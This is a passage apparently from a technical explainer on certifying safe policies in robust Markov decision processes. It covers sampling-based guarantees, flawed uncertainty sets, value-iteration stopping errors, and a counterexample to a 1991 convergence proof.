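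The engineer can then state, with confidence 1 − β, that the policy violates the limit under at most a fraction ε of kernels. For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, 688 sampled kernels are enough, regardless of the number of states or unknown parameters. The confidence level describes the random draw of kernels. If many engineers followed this procedure with policies that fail under more than 1% of kernels, at most one in a thousand would approve their policy.

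Scenario methods also use the sample to choose the policy, requiring it to meet the limit under every sampled kernel. The formula above no longer applies, because the chosen policy may fit the sample by luck. If there are K candidate policies, a sufficient condition is K(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For the 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies of an agent with 100 states and two actions, this takes 7,585 kernels. The sample size grows slowly with K, but finding a policy that meets the limit under every sampled kernel is still NP-hard.

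None of this bounds the worst case, because the remaining fraction ε may contain kernels that make an accident certain. Suppose a system has 20 unknown parameters between 0 and 1 and fails only if all of them exceed 0.9. Under uniform sampling, the bad kernels make up a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of the set. Even a million draws would almost certainly miss them, and the statement about 1% of kernels would still be correct.

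The fraction of bad kernels also depends on how the engineer draws them. If a policy fails when p is below 0.01 and the engineer draws p uniformly between 0 and 1, then 1% of kernels are bad. If the engineer draws √p uniformly instead, 10% are bad, although the uncertainty set is the same. When kernels really vary at random, as when a factory's robots each have slightly different friction, the engineer can sample from the same distribution as production, and ε then limits the share of robots that violate the requirement. For a single unknown world, ε is the probability of failure only if the sampling distribution correctly describes the engineer's uncertainty about that world.

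### When the estimated set misses the true kernel

Statistical procedures for building U allow a probability α that the true kernel lies outside it, and many stay within that limit only when there is enough data. Suppose a dangerous transition has a true probability of 1% and an engineer observes 100 trials. The probability that the transition never occurs in them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the estimate p̂ is zero, and so is the usual margin of error, which is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)). The nominal 95% interval then contains only zero, so every policy appears safe from this transition. An exact method would give an upper limit of about 3%.

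Confidence also falls when separate estimates are combined. With 100 states and two actions, the kernel has 200 rows. If each row's set contains the true row with probability 95% and the estimates are independent, the probability that all 200 do is below 0.004%. To reach 95% overall, the engineer can allow each set only a 0.025% chance of missing its row, which makes every set larger.

Coupled sets avoid this problem by treating all the data together, but they need the right margin. Li and colleagues describe a set that contains every kernel whose log-likelihood is within δ of the maximum, where δ is half a quantile of a chi-squared distribution. They use S − 1 degrees of freedom, where S is the number of states, which is correct for a single row of the kernel. The whole kernel has SA(S − 1) free probabilities, where A is the number of actions, and Wilks's theorem on likelihood ratios requires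 one degree of freedom for each. With ten states and two actions, δ should be about 106 for 95% coverage, but nine degrees of freedom give 8.5. For large samples, the true kernel's log-likelihood is on average about 90 below the maximum, so the smaller set would almost never contain the true kernel.

### Stopping early and rounding

Value iteration approaches the right answer without reaching it, so it matters whether the final estimate is too high or too low. In the earlier delivery example, the policy of driving slowly guarantees 68.75 from the working state. Suppose value iteration for this policy starts from a guess of 100 in both states and stops once a round changes neither value by more than 0.01. It stops after 57 rounds with an estimate of 68.83. A safety check that requires at least 68.8 would pass this policy, even though the policy guarantees only 68.75.

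The change in the last round understates the error because many more small changes would follow. With a discount factor γ, the remaining error can be γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. This factor is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 999 for γ = 0.999.

A final correction makes the bound valid. Let c be the largest amount by which any value v(s) exceeds the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation for the policy. Subtracting c/(1 − γ) from every value gives valid lower bounds, because the results satisfy the inequalities of the certification linear program. In the example, this lowers the bound by 0.08 to 68.75. If the engineer makes this correction in exact arithmetic, rounding errors in the earlier rounds cannot invalidate the certificate.

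Errors can be much larger in undiscounted safety problems. Suppose that at every step a process has an accident with probability 10⁻⁷, ends safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of an eventual accident is 1/2. Value iteration starting from zero gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷ after one round. A program that stops when the change is below 10⁻⁶ would report this estimate, which is about five million times too low. A second calculation starting from a risk of 1 would still be close to 1, and the gap between the two estimates would show that the calculation had not converged.

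The same errors affect the search for a good policy. In *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025) prove that choosing the actions that look best under the current values loses at most 4γ/(1 − γ) times the residual in robust value. The residual is the largest change that one more round would make to the values. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a residual of 0.001 allows a loss of up to about 0.4. Their algorithm can handle inexact rounds, but at this discount factor each round must be accurate to about 10⁻⁷ to meet an overall tolerance of 0.01.

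Researchers do not always follow such rules. In one comparison, Li and colleagues calculated that an existing gradient method would need more than 10¹⁸ steps to guarantee an accuracy of 0.01 on a model with 100 states. They instead stopped the method when a step changed the value by at most 0.00002, a criterion they acknowledge has no theoretical justification.

### An algorithm that can loop forever

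In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak published one of the earliest methods meant to be faster than value iteration. It fixes the choices of both the agent and nature, solves the resulting linear equations exactly, and then updates both sets of choices. It is fast but can cycle forever between wrong answers. In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski added a safeguard that shortens each step until the sum of the squared residuals falls by enough, and they published a proof that the algorithm always converges.

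Badger and colleagues found a counterexample with three states and γ = 0.6. The agent has only one action, so the task is to certify a fixed policy. Nature chooses only in the first state, where it sends the process either to a state that earns 1/2 at every step or to one that loses 1/2 at every step. The reward in the first state is −√2/2 either way.

The second option is obviously worse for the agent, but with a starting guess of zero for every state, the two look the same. If the algorithm picks the first option, a step of length t changes the sum of squared residuals from 1 to about

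1 + 0.12t + 1.13t²

This is above 1 for every positive t, so no step is short enough, and the algorithm keeps shortening the step forever. The published proof did not account for the kink that such a tie creates in the quantity being reduced, where a step that should lower the quantity may not.

An endless loop could lead to a false certificate if a program with a time limit returns the last values it computed. The replacement that Badger and colleagues propose tries the fast step and checks whether the residual has fallen by at least a factor of γ, allowing for small computational errors. If it has not, the algorithm repairs the result with ordinary rounds of value iteration or discards it. On large inventory problems, its median time was 85 seconds, compared with more than six and a half hours for value iteration.
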